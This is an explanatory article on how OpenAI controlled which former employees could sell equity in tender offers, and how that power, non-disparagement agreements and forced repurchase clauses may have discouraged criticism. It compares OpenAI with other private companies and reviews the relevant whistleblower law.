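# OpenAI's control over share sales and the speech of its former employees

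## Why does it matter who may sell shares in a private company?

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had given itself the power to decide which former employees could sell their equity in it. In June, the broadcaster CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) added that OpenAI could also buy back former employees' equity, whether or not they wanted to sell. Someone who resigns from an AI company over safety knows things about it that few outsiders do, and may have most of their wealth in equity they can sell only when the company allows it. That person has a reason to keep quiet even if no contract forbids them to speak.

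### How OpenAI paid its staff

Equity is a share in the ownership of a company. Startups give it to employees as part of their pay, partly to save cash and partly because employees who own equity gain when the company grows. Equity at OpenAI has been unusually valuable. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that stock-based pay there averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000.

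Employees earn equity gradually, a process called vesting. OpenAI's grants vested evenly over four years, as Raines explains in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, so someone with a $2 million grant who left after three years would leave with $1.5 million in vested equity and lose the rest. Many companies add a "cliff", under which nothing vests until the first anniversary. OpenAI dropped its cliff in late 2025, according to Walker (2025) in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Losing unvested equity on departure is normal, but employees assume that vested equity is theirs. As Vox put it, they no more expect a company to take it back than to reclaim salary it has already paid.

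In 2024 OpenAI's staff held "profit participation units" rather than ordinary shares. Each unit gave its holder a claim on a portion of the company's future profits. Employees did not have to pay for the units, as they would have had to with stock options. But OpenAI had no profits to distribute, and Raines cites an estimate that it could lose as much as $5 billion that year. A unit was therefore worth whatever an investor would pay for it, and if the company never made a profit, a holder who never found a buyer would end up with nothing. According to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for OpenAI staff, the company has since converted the units into common stock, and its newer grants are often restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date.

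### Why holders cannot simply sell

A Google employee who wants cash can sell Google shares on the stock market on any trading day. No exchange lists a private company's shares, so a shareholder has to find a buyer willing to trust a company that publishes little financial information.

A shareholder who has found a willing buyer usually still needs the company's permission to sell. In a public warning about unauthorised dealers, OpenAI (2025) stated that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any attempt to do so is void. The restriction also covers pledging the equity as security for a loan, and common workarounds such as "forward" contracts, in which a holder takes money now and promises to deliver the equity later. OpenAI warned that these workarounds may invalidate the underlying equity, which would leave the seller worse off.

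Private companies commonly limit share sales because they want to know who owns them, and US securities law restricts the resale of shares in private companies anyway. In mid-2024 OpenAI had no prospect of a stock market listing and was too expensive for anyone to acquire, so, as CNBC observed, staff could get money out in the near term only by selling their existing equity. In practice, they could do so only in sales OpenAI had arranged or approved.

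### How a tender offer works

Such sales are usually tender offers, in which eligible holders may sell a limited amount of equity at a set price. OpenAI arranged one in late 2024, and *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) shows how many of the terms a company and its chosen buyer can settle between them.

In this sale, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity. Outside investors are the more common buyers, but a company can also buy the equity itself, as OpenAI did in a 2026 tender that Calcalist reported.

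Individual sellers do not negotiate the price. SoftBank offered $210 a share, in line with the $157 billion valuation that investors had put on OpenAI that October. According to *Tender Offers*, a guide by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, companies generally start from the price in their latest funding round but often take 5% to 20% off for common stock.

Eligibility is the step that matters most for former employees. In the SoftBank sale, holders qualified only if they had received their equity more than two years earlier, which left about 400 current and former staff. The company has great freedom to set such criteria because it is private. According to McKinnon's *Ask a MoFo*, a lawyers' guide to the US rules, a tender for a public company's shares must be open to every holder of that class of shares, pay everyone the best price paid to anyone, and reduce everyone's sale in the same proportion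 if too many people want to sell. These requirements don't apply to private companies. Rules against fraud still do, and Gunderson Dettmer advises companies to be ready to explain, and perhaps defend, their criteria to eligible holders, but this advice doesn't cover holders the company has left out.

There is normally a cap on how much each person may sell. SoftBank's was $10 million. Elsewhere the cap for current employees is often a percentage, with 20% of vested shares a common figure, so that they still have a stake in the company's growth. Former employees can frequently sell everything, because companies like to have fewer outside owners to keep track of. (OpenAI's earlier tenders did the reverse and gave former staff the lower cap.)

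Holders had until 24 December to decide whether to sell. US rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days. Carlton Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program* explains that, since April 2026, the minimum has been 10 business days for a private company buying its own shares for cash at a fixed price. Anyone who misses the window, or whom the company excludes, has to wait for the next tender. OpenAI had told its staff only that it would try to hold one about once a year.

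Finally, a tender is oversubscribed when holders want to sell more than the buyers have agreed to take. OpenAI counted $2 billion of eligible stock, and SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell, the public-company rule would have let each person sell 80% of what they offered. OpenAI's rule let current employees sell first, up to $10 million each. Former employees shared what remained, though each could sell at least $2 million. For example, if current employees had offered $1.4 billion of the $2 billion (a hypothetical split), former employees would have offered $600 million and sold $200 million, or one third, before counting the $2 million floor.

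### The dispute over non-disparagement, May 2024

OpenAI's control over share sales became public through a dispute about speech. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (2024) described the exit agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. Its non-disparagement provision barred signatories for life from criticising the company, even with true statements. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

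The promise was part of a general release, the document in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. The exit letter from OpenAI (2024) gave people 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI, left without signing. He confirmed publicly that he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum by doing so.

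Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 18 May that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said he had not known about it, and apologised. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, with an exception for agreements in which the company had made the same promise in return.

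According to OpenAI, Kokotajlo had not lost his units. But he had to decide whether to sign before he could know that, and he believed that refusing would cost him the money.

### Cancellation, exclusion and forced repurchase

The May promises were about cancellation, which means taking away vested equity without payment. They did not mention two other powers OpenAI had over the same equity.

OpenAI could exclude holders from share sales, leaving them with all their units but unable to sell them in its tenders. It had already used this as a threat. Vox reported in a second story on 22 May that one departing employee had refused to sign and sought legal advice. The company then stopped warning him that he could lose his units and warned him instead that he could not sell them.

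The other was forced repurchase, in which the company buys a holder's equity regardless of the holder's wishes. OpenAI's documents provided for this at "fair market value", so the holder would receive something. The harm depends on who sets the value and when. If the price is accurate, the holder loses only future growth, but at OpenAI that loss would have been large. Investors valued the company at a little over $80 billion in the spring of 2024 and at $852 billion in the 2026 tender. (The price of a single unit may have risen less, since a company that raises money issues new equity.) If the price is close to zero, forced repurchase has effectively the same result as cancellation.

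A company that controls who may sell its shares can truthfully say it has never cancelled anyone's equity and still have a strong hold over the people who own it. Vox made this point about Altman's post. If only those who sign may sell, shareholders must sign to get any money from a sale, even though the company has clawed nothing back. OpenAI told CNBC in June that it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0, which doesn't rule out a repurchase at some other price. It also said that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price, but OpenAI decided who was eligible. Both statements may well be true, and having these powers doesn't prove that OpenAI intended to use them. Later in June, it changed its policy on exclusion and forced repurchase.

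### What the risk of exclusion costs a critic

An invented example gives a sense of the sums. A former researcher holds vested units worth $5 million. (That is a realistic figure: $2 billion of eligible stock among some 400 people, as in the SoftBank sale, averages $5 million each.) The researcher would like to criticise the company's safety work in public, and thinks there is a 5% chance that doing so will lead to exclusion from future tenders. The expected cost of speaking is the probability of exclusion, times the share of the units' value that exclusion destroys, times what the units are worth:

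- If exclusion makes the units worthless, 0.05 × 1 × $5,000,000 = $250,000.
- If exclusion only delays a sale, and the delay halves their value, 0.05 × 0.5 × $5,000,000 = $125,000.

In the second case, a wait of about five years would be long enough if the holder discounts future money at 15% a year and the units do not rise in price meanwhile. The assumption about price is important, because a holder who could not sell in 2024 but could in 2026 might have gained a lot by waiting, though nobody in 2024 could have counted on that.

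The first figure, however, is probably too low for most people, because it equates a small chance of losing nearly everything with a certain loss of the average amount. Economists often assume instead that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to that person. On that assumption, if the researcher has $500,000 in other savings, they would pay about $620,000 to remove the 5% risk. The researcher bears this risk alone and has little to gain personally, because if the criticism makes the company more careful, the benefit goes to the public at large.

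The calculation holds even if the company never excludes anybody. The 5% is the researcher's own estimate of the risk, and vague rules keep it above zero because a holder who does not know what would lead to exclusion cannot rule it out. If the estimate is high enough to keep everyone silent, the company never has a critic to punish, so the absence of exclusions is weak evidence that the power did no harm. Critics who spoke out and then sold their shares without trouble would be much better evidence, and would give the next person reason to make a lower estimate.

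An estimate below 5% might also be reasonable. A company that shut a well-known critic out of a tender would risk a lawsuit and bad press, and its current staff, who will be former staff one day, would notice. At 1%, the expected cost in the first case falls to $50,000, which some people, but not all, would accept in order to speak.

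## What did OpenAI's documents allow, and how did it run its share sales?

OpenAI's power over its employees' equity came mostly from one contract, the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was a holding company that OpenAI set up to handle the equity, and another OpenAI company, OpenAI GP, managed it. Staff held their units in a related company, Aestas Management Company, and the contract's rules on departure applied to each employee through that company. Vox publicized the contract on 22 May 2024. On 11 June, CNBC reported on the contract's repurchase clause and on internal documents about how OpenAI ran its past share sales.

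### What the Aestas agreement allowed

The short clause on tender offers lets the manager decide how many units people may sell, when, at what price, and which holders may take part. Vox called this absolute discretion. That phrase appears only in other clauses, but the description is fair because this clause sets no criteria for the manager's decisions and does not require the manager to give reasons.

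Aestas had some ordinary reasons to control its ownership. In the same agreement, OpenAI banned transfers that would leave Aestas with more than 2,000 holders of record or turn it into a "publicly traded partnership". A company with that many holders may have to publish regular financial reports even if its shares aren't listed on an exchange, and US law generally taxes publicly traded partnerships as corporations. These are reasons to be careful about who buys, but they don't explain why the manager would need to choose which existing holders could sell, since a former employee who cannot sell still counts as a holder.

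A separate clause gave people who left 60 days to sign a general release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". If they did not, OpenAI would cancel their units. The clause describes a release of legal claims up to the date of departure and does not mention criticism, so an employee who read it on joining would have had no reason to expect to have to promise never to criticize OpenAI. OpenAI could add that promise because it decided which releases were acceptable.

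On paper, cancellation under this clause was automatic, so if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, it must have left its own clause unenforced.

Vox also reported that OpenAI could reduce vested equity to zero for anyone it terminated. The text is narrower than that. OpenAI could remove a holder on any of six grounds, one of which was simply no longer working there, but only three of the six also allowed it to cancel vested units. Two of those three are technical and concern matters such as holders who acquired their units improperly. The other applied if there was "cause", or if the company decided in good faith that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. (Disclosing confidential information was a ground for removal, but oddly not one of the three.)

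"Materially adverse" could plausibly cover a damaging critic. The clause probably did not apply to someone who had already resigned, because it is about removing members, and OpenAI's exit letter ended a person's membership on their last day. People still working at OpenAI were therefore the most exposed to it.

Forced repurchase was a clearer danger to former employees. A person who left became an "assignee", with a claim on profits but no say in the company. OpenAI could buy out any assignee for cash at fair market value, "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion". Current staff were members, so the clause didn't apply to them until they left. Signing the general release did not protect former employees from a buyout.

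Some former employees feared that the repurchase price could be nothing. They told CNBC that whenever they received units, they had to send the US Internal Revenue Service a document giving the fair market value of the grant as $0. CNBC saw a copy. The repurchase clause also used the phrase "fair market value", so they asked OpenAI whether they could lose their equity without payment.

By 2024 that reading would have been hard to defend. Under US tax practice, a claim on future profits alone is usually valued at zero on the day it is granted, because the holder would receive nothing if the company sold everything and closed that day. A repurchase years later would raise the question of what the units were worth by then, and investors had been paying large sums for them. Still, the repurchase clause contains no method for setting the price, and a former employee would have struggled to dispute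 the price OpenAI set. Assignees had no right to see the company's books. Once a year they could pay an accounting firm to review the financial statements, but the firm could tell them only whether they had received the distributions they were due.

### What OpenAI told people who were leaving

Departing staff encountered these powers in their exit papers. In one set from 2024, OpenAI made the release void unless the person signed it within seven days. Anyone who missed that deadline still had most of the 60 days left, but would have needed OpenAI to reissue the document. Those who signed also declared that they were acting without duress and had either taken legal advice or chosen not to.

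Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases. One person asked for another week, and an OpenAI representative replied that the documents needed a signature "within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI replied that not signing "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Most people signed the documents.

OpenAI dropped its threat to the units of the man who refused to sign and took legal advice, and instead threatened his ability to sell them. Under his new papers, anyone who did not sign the exit documents, including the general release, would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that OpenAI arranged. OpenAI cited the Aestas agreement as its authority, which led Vox's reporter to read the agreement.

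Vox noted that OpenAI had switched to a new approach instead of defending the legality of the old one. Its reporter could not establish who had authorised the change, so the motive can only be inferred. OpenAI could easily support the new threat from the contract, which let the manager choose who took part in any sale.

It is unclear how many people received this threat. Vox traced it to one person's papers. CNBC quoted the same sentence from an exit agreement it had seen, which may have been the same document. The 2024 papers with the seven-day deadline do not mention tender offers.

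CNBC also found a broader condition in the exit paperwork. Even people who had signed everything could take part in share sales only if they complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". OpenAI wrote the policies and judged whether someone had followed them. A former employee considering an interview with a journalist could check what the release prohibited, but could not be confident how OpenAI would apply its policies at the next tender.

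### Who signed the documents

Altman, who said he had not known about the cancellation provision, signed the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023 three times. He signed once as chief executive of OpenAI GP, the manager, and twice on behalf of the members of Aestas, so OpenAI signed for both sides. OpenAI GP could sign for the members because it was acting as their "attorney-in-fact".

Other executives signed the exit papers. According to Vox, Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the letter about keeping vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release with the non-disparagement promise.

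Gizmodo wrote that the leaked documents suggested Altman knew about the clauses. A signature is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the agreement runs to more than 50 pages of dense legal text and chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers drafted. The exit letter is harder to explain this way, because it is short and states the condition on vested units in one plain sentence. Kwon told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for the delay. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have entered the agreement without Altman's knowledge, and did not get a direct answer.

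### How OpenAI ran its first three tender rounds

OpenAI held tender rounds in mid-2021, between April and June 2023, and between November 2023 and March 2024. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led the third at a valuation of about $86 billion. *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that this sale was in its final stages when the board fired Altman in November 2023. The board soon reinstated him. *OpenAI CEO Says Company Could Become Benefit Corporation Akin to Rivals Anthropic* (Holmes, Mascarenhas and Hornstein, June 2024) reported that employees had cashed out more than $800 million in two sales over the previous year.

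OpenAI did not run these rounds as single sales open to everyone on the same terms. Internal documents that CNBC obtained describe separate arrangements for three groups:

| Group | When they sold | Most each person could sell | How they sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current employees | First | $10 million | Tender offer |
| Former employees | Typically months later | $2 million | Tender offer |
| Former employees working for competitors | Not reported | Not reported | Direct sale to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved |

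The $10 million and $2 million caps applied in at least two of the rounds. OpenAI had also held "donation rounds", in which current employees could give some of their vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. According to messages that CNBC saw, any future donation rounds would probably be open only to active employees.

The lower cap kept former employees dependent on OpenAI for longer. A current employee with $5 million in vested units could have sold them all in one round. A former employee with the same units would have needed three rounds at a constant price, and OpenAI had held only three in its history. In each round the manager could decide who took part, so someone who might have spoken freely after selling everything would have had to consider the company's reaction for several more years.

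OpenAI said in the internal document that it dealt with former employees separately to avoid delays for current staff and to find out how much current staff wanted to sell before committing to terms for anyone else.

The channel for people at competitors was meant to protect confidential information. OpenAI wrote that the law required it to share certain information with every buyer and seller in the same tender offer. It said that in earlier offers it had disclosed detailed financial data, as well as non-public information about deals with Microsoft that were still being negotiated. This is believable, because Victor and Woo reported in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that one tender came out of a process that had begun alongside talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft.

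Any company would hesitate to send such information to people who work for a rival, so the separate channel had a reasonable purpose. But if a direct sale kept OpenAI's financial data from the sellers, they had less information for judging the price, and the buyer was sometimes OpenAI itself. The wish to avoid delays explains why other former employees sold later, but not why their cap was one fifth of the cap for current staff. A shortage of buyers might have explained the lower cap, but CNBC did not report that OpenAI gave this reason.

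Larry Albukerk, whose firm EB Exchange helps technology workers sell shares in private companies, told CNBC that treating former employees as opponents can damage morale even when the contract allows it.

### What OpenAI's assurances covered

Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used exclusion from tender offers against former employees, or planned to. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been "eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. Vox had asked because someone who would not sign had been threatened, but the answer was about people who had moved to another employer.

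OpenAI's June statement to CNBC about equal prices also said that eligible people had received "opportunities for liquidity" regardless of where they worked "or what they signed at departure". If that last phrase covered people who had signed nothing, OpenAI had not carried out the threat in the exit papers, at least up to that point. But it could also mean only that it made no difference which version of the exit agreement a person had signed. And if OpenAI treated people as ineligible because they had refused to sign, the statement did not cover them.

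The assurance of "the same price" is also limited. OpenAI could honor it while letting a current employee sell $10 million of equity and a former employee sell $2 million several months later. If the company's value had risen in the meantime, the former employee would have to choose between selling at an outdated price and waiting for another round. "Opportunities for liquidity" is a broader term than "tender offers", so it can include the direct sales that OpenAI arranged for people at competitors, who could not join the tenders.

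Neither Vox nor CNBC reported a case in which OpenAI shut someone out of a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. The differences in treatment that CNBC documented depended on whether a person still worked at OpenAI and, if not, whether they worked for a competitor. OpenAI ended most of those differences later in June.

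## Did this power discourage criticism, and was it usual or lawful?

In 2024 several former OpenAI employees told reporters they feared the company would retaliate through their equity. Most feared that it would cancel their equity, and only a few mentioned being excluded from share sales. The clearest evidence that exclusion worried anyone is an email that one former employee sent to OpenAI in late May and shared with CNBC.

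OpenAI had just promised not to cancel vested units, but the former employee wrote that there were further questions to settle before he and others could "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity". He asked whether OpenAI would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances", and whether, and when, it would force anyone to sell at fair market value. He had received no answer by the time CNBC spoke to him, though OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries.

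Vox's sources had a similar worry. The Aestas agreement gave OpenAI so many ways to retaliate that they took little comfort from a promise to give up any one of them. The man OpenAI threatened with exclusion after he refused to sign spoke of a "legal retaliation toolbox".

Other testimony from those weeks is angrier but less relevant to share sales. An employee who resigned in early June posted a message in the "core" channel of OpenAI's internal Slack, tagging the chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that the news about clawback provisions in the exit papers had left him "shocked and angered", and that after hearing the leadership's responses his trust in them was "completely broken". Altman often spoke of a duty to develop artificial general intelligence safely, and the employee asked how anyone could trust him with that when he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening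 departing staff. The message is about cancellation, and its author was willing to criticise Altman in front of colleagues, although where the public could not see it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left without signing, also described a fear that his equity would be cancelled. In his statement of 4 June, reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8* (2024), he explained that he and his wife had expected to lose the equity and had decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. William Saunders, another former employee, commented only on the wording of OpenAI's later emails, which stated that the company "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Jacob Hilton, also formerly of OpenAI, listed dismissal and lawsuits as things staff might still fear once the company had withdrawn its threats to vested equity, but did not mention tender offers.

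Beth Barnes, a former employee who signed, described the effect on her in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that asked former staff to declare whether they were free to speak. She went on to lead research at METR, which evaluates AI models, and sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. Barnes was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her selling it, and as far as she could recall, financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought signing probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements.

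Barnes did feel restricted, and believed that many other researchers did too, but she put it down mainly to other causes:

- confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person observed inside the company;
- the informal power of AI companies, which can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there;
- the wish of many researchers to be neutral experts and not campaigners.

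Her account shows that the power over share sales could deter only people who knew about it, and many holders probably did not before Vox published the Aestas terms on 22 May 2024. The non-disparagement agreement is a much better explanation for silence before that date. OpenAI changed its policy on share sales in late June, so the period in which former staff widely knew of the power but had no assurance about its use lasted only about a month. People who doubted that the new policy would last had reason to stay careful for longer.

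### Critics who spoke anyway

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter that became known as "Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to promise, among other things, not to "retaliate for risk-related criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" covers more than cancelling, so a company that made this promise could not have punished a critic by excluding them from a tender offer or forcing them to sell. OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but she did not address the demand.

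Five former OpenAI employees signed by name while OpenAI could still exclude them from share sales, and at least one of them, Kokotajlo, still had his units. The remaining risk did not keep these five quiet. But two other former employees signed anonymously, as did all four current ones. The current employees could have lost their jobs. The two who had already left must have been worried about something else, which may have been their equity, a lawsuit or the reaction of a new employer.

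Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called the letter a serious error. He objected mainly to a different demand, for protection for people who disclose confidential information, which he thought would destroy trust between safety staff and their colleagues. He also argued that staff at AI companies had always been free to discuss the dangers of AI in public, with their leaders' support. In October 2025 Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company himself after Encode, a three-person nonprofit, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate it. He wrote that the company's conduct did not look good and that he was speaking up at "possibly a risk to my whole career" (Fortune, 2025). He mentioned his career but not equity, which fits Barnes's view that informal power matters more.

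The boldest criticism from someone known to hold a lot of OpenAI equity came from Todor Markov in April 2025. Markov, who had moved to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was one of twelve former employees who asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the brief, they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, Markov also submitted a three-page declaration in which he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity.

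Markov was probably among those with the most to fear from exclusion from share sales, because he held a lot of OpenAI equity, worked for a rival, and publicly called the chief executive a liar. Yet the financial risk he described was that Musk might win and reduce the value of the shares, and he did not mention exclusion. Goldman's article does not report whether Markov or any of the other eleven had sold equity since speaking out.

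The brief also came ten months after OpenAI changed its policy, so it is not evidence that the earlier policy was harmless. The group of public critics is also small. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright signed both the 2024 letter and the 2025 brief. Later in April 2025, nine former employees signed an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure (Goldman, 2025). By comparison, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the company's exit agreements.

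### Why silence is hard to interpret

The rest of those 500 did not necessarily stay silent out of fear. Most people never publicly criticise a former employer, and some of OpenAI's former staff presumably think well of it.

Others had reasons for silence unrelated to money. Jeremy Schlatter worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit, and had no equity. After the company released him from his non-disparagement agreement in 2024, he wanted to say so publicly, but noticed he was still bound not to acknowledge that the agreement had ever existed. He kept quiet until he had written to OpenAI and received permission. His silence could easily have been mistaken for fear of losing equity. Confidentiality also limits what critics can say. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested it as one reason the accusations accompanying the June 2024 letter were so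 thin.

The testimony that Vox and CNBC collected is also biased toward understating the fear, because the people who are most afraid are the least likely to talk to a journalist, even anonymously.

A better test would compare what the same people were willing to say before and after they had sold all their equity. Barnes comes close to such a case. She had sold everything by the end of 2023 and says she still felt unable to share criticism of AI companies beyond a few people she trusted. That suggests equity was not the main thing holding her back, though the agreement she had signed also bound her for some of that time. Hers is only one case, but together with the rest of the testimony it suggests that the threat of exclusion more likely added to other, stronger pressures than silenced many people by itself.

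### Did other companies do the same?

The usual defence of OpenAI is that all private companies keep this kind of control. "It sounds like they are playing hardball," Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC, but he added that OpenAI was far from alone, because private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over buying back their equity. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of OpenAI, agreed that stopping certain employees from selling would not be very unusual.

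Brayley is right that companies have this discretion, and most use it to exclude former employees from tender offers altogether, according to Axios' *Rippling bans share sales by ex-employees who now work for rivals* (2024). OpenAI usually let them sell some shares, which was fairly generous by that standard.

A company that bars every former employee from selling shares cannot use access to share sales to influence what they say, because they cannot sell whether they speak or not. The pressure to keep quiet arises when former staff can normally sell but the company can exclude individuals. The useful comparison is therefore with companies that let former staff sell, and with their reasons for excluding people.

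| Company and date | Could former staff sell? | Reported grounds for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2024 | Yes, usually later and with a lower cap | Not signing the exit documents; breaking company policies "as determined by OpenAI" |
| SpaceX, 2024 | Yes, unless barred | "An act of dishonesty against the company"; breaking written policies; other reasons |
| Rippling, June 2024 | Yes, with exceptions | Working for one of eight named rivals, among other restrictions |
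| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Less than two years' service |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, at least some | Less than one year's service |

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had the terms most like OpenAI's. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could ban past and present employees from its tender offers for dishonesty or for breaking company policy. It could also buy back vested shares within six months of a person's departure, and at $0 a share if it had fired the person for cause. OpenAI's right to buy people out had no time limit. One former SpaceX employee said such terms "keep everyone under their control, even if they have left the company", and that a ban "effectively zeros out your shares, at least for a long time". The same person said SpaceX also pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements.

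OpenAI was not the only company with such powers, but the closest match was also unusual. Mary Russell, a lawyer who specialises in stock options, told TechCrunch that it sounded unusual to exclude people from a tender offer for misconduct. She also thought it unusual for a traditional startup to claim the right to buy back vested shares from people who had done nothing wrong.

Rippling, which makes software for managing staff, said it excluded people at rivals because it did not want them to see the financial information that sellers receive. OpenAI gave the same reason for its separate channel. Axios found Rippling's reason defensible but overstated, since the company was sending the same information to hundreds of other people. Rippling's rule is much less worrying than OpenAI's for someone thinking of criticising the company, because former employees can check whether a new employer is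 on the list of eight, and criticism does not get them excluded.

Length of service is an equally clear test. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of each person's shares, with a limit of $2 million, from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported a one-year requirement for a sale of $5 billion to $6 billion in February 2026. People Matters reported only that the sale would include "some former staff" and that its terms could still change. These are the announced terms of particular sales, but Anthropic's underlying contracts may give it as much discretion as OpenAI had.

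Another defence is that nobody has to accept a job on these terms. Ravi Parikh, whose post Mowshowitz quoted, advised people comparing job offers to treat $1 million in OpenAI equity as worth far less than the same amount from Anthropic, partly because OpenAI controlled how much they could sell. If candidates do that, OpenAI has to offer more to make up for its control over sales. But candidates can only do that if they know the terms. A former SpaceX employee said that people there often did not know about the dishonesty condition when they first signed up, and Barnes had not realised that OpenAI could stop her selling.

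Larry Albukerk, the broker who warned about morale, also saw a disadvantage for the company. He told CNBC that all employees eventually become former employees, and "you want people to root for you even after they leave".

### What the law protects

The strongest legal criticism that CNBC collected was about OpenAI's treatment of people who had joined competitors, not its treatment of critics. One lawyer, who asked not to be named because of conflicts with clients, said this treatment left a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit. Another unnamed lawyer called it "undue pressure".

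CNBC tied the argument to a rule that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had approved in April 2024. The rule would have banned agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor or penalise them for doing so. It never took effect, because a federal judge in Texas struck it down in August 2024, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. California has its own long-standing ban on most non-compete agreements, which might help a former employee whom OpenAI treated worse for joining a rival but would not help one it excluded for giving an interview.

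Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to the authorities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, forbids "any action to impede" a person from telling it about possible violations of securities law. This rule covers former employees and applies to private companies. Threatening to bar someone from a tender offer for talking to the SEC would probably break the rule, but doing so for talking to a newspaper would not.

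In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC under this rule. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures. A win for the whistleblowers would have left the company's discretion over share sales in place, because the complaint was about the agreements staff had signed.

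The "Right to Warn" letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no law has been broken, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone suitable inside the company, so public criticism is again unprotected. The law's general ban on retaliation could cover exclusion from a share sale, but its definition of a covered employee does not mention people who have left, so a former employee would first have to persuade a court that the law applied.

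The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect a wider range of AI workers across the country. As introduced, it covers reports of lawbreaking or dangers to public safety made to regulators, to Congress or within the company, but not criticism made directly to the public. Its broad ban on retaliation could arguably cover shutting a former employee out of a tender offer, although the bill does not mention share sales.

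## What did OpenAI change, and have the changes held?

In May 2024, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity but kept its control over share sales. Over the next two months, former employees, a journalist and five US senators asked it to limit or give up that control.

### What people asked for

Kelsey Piper, who broke the story, called OpenAI's release of former staff from non-disparagement obligations "a huge step forward" but thought the company still had far to go. In Vox on 22 May, she called on it to promise not to stop anyone from selling their equity because they had criticised the company or refused to sign a document.

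That promise would have been valuable but hard to enforce, because it depends on OpenAI's motive. If OpenAI shut someone out after a critical interview and gave another reason, that person would have to prove that the interview was the real reason.

The former employee who emailed OpenAI in late May had asked for something easier to check, a list of the circumstances in which it would use its powers. Critics could have used even a long list to work out whether OpenAI might use those powers against them. The open letter of 4 June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made a broader demand that would also have ruled out lower caps or delays that a company imposed in response to criticism about risk.

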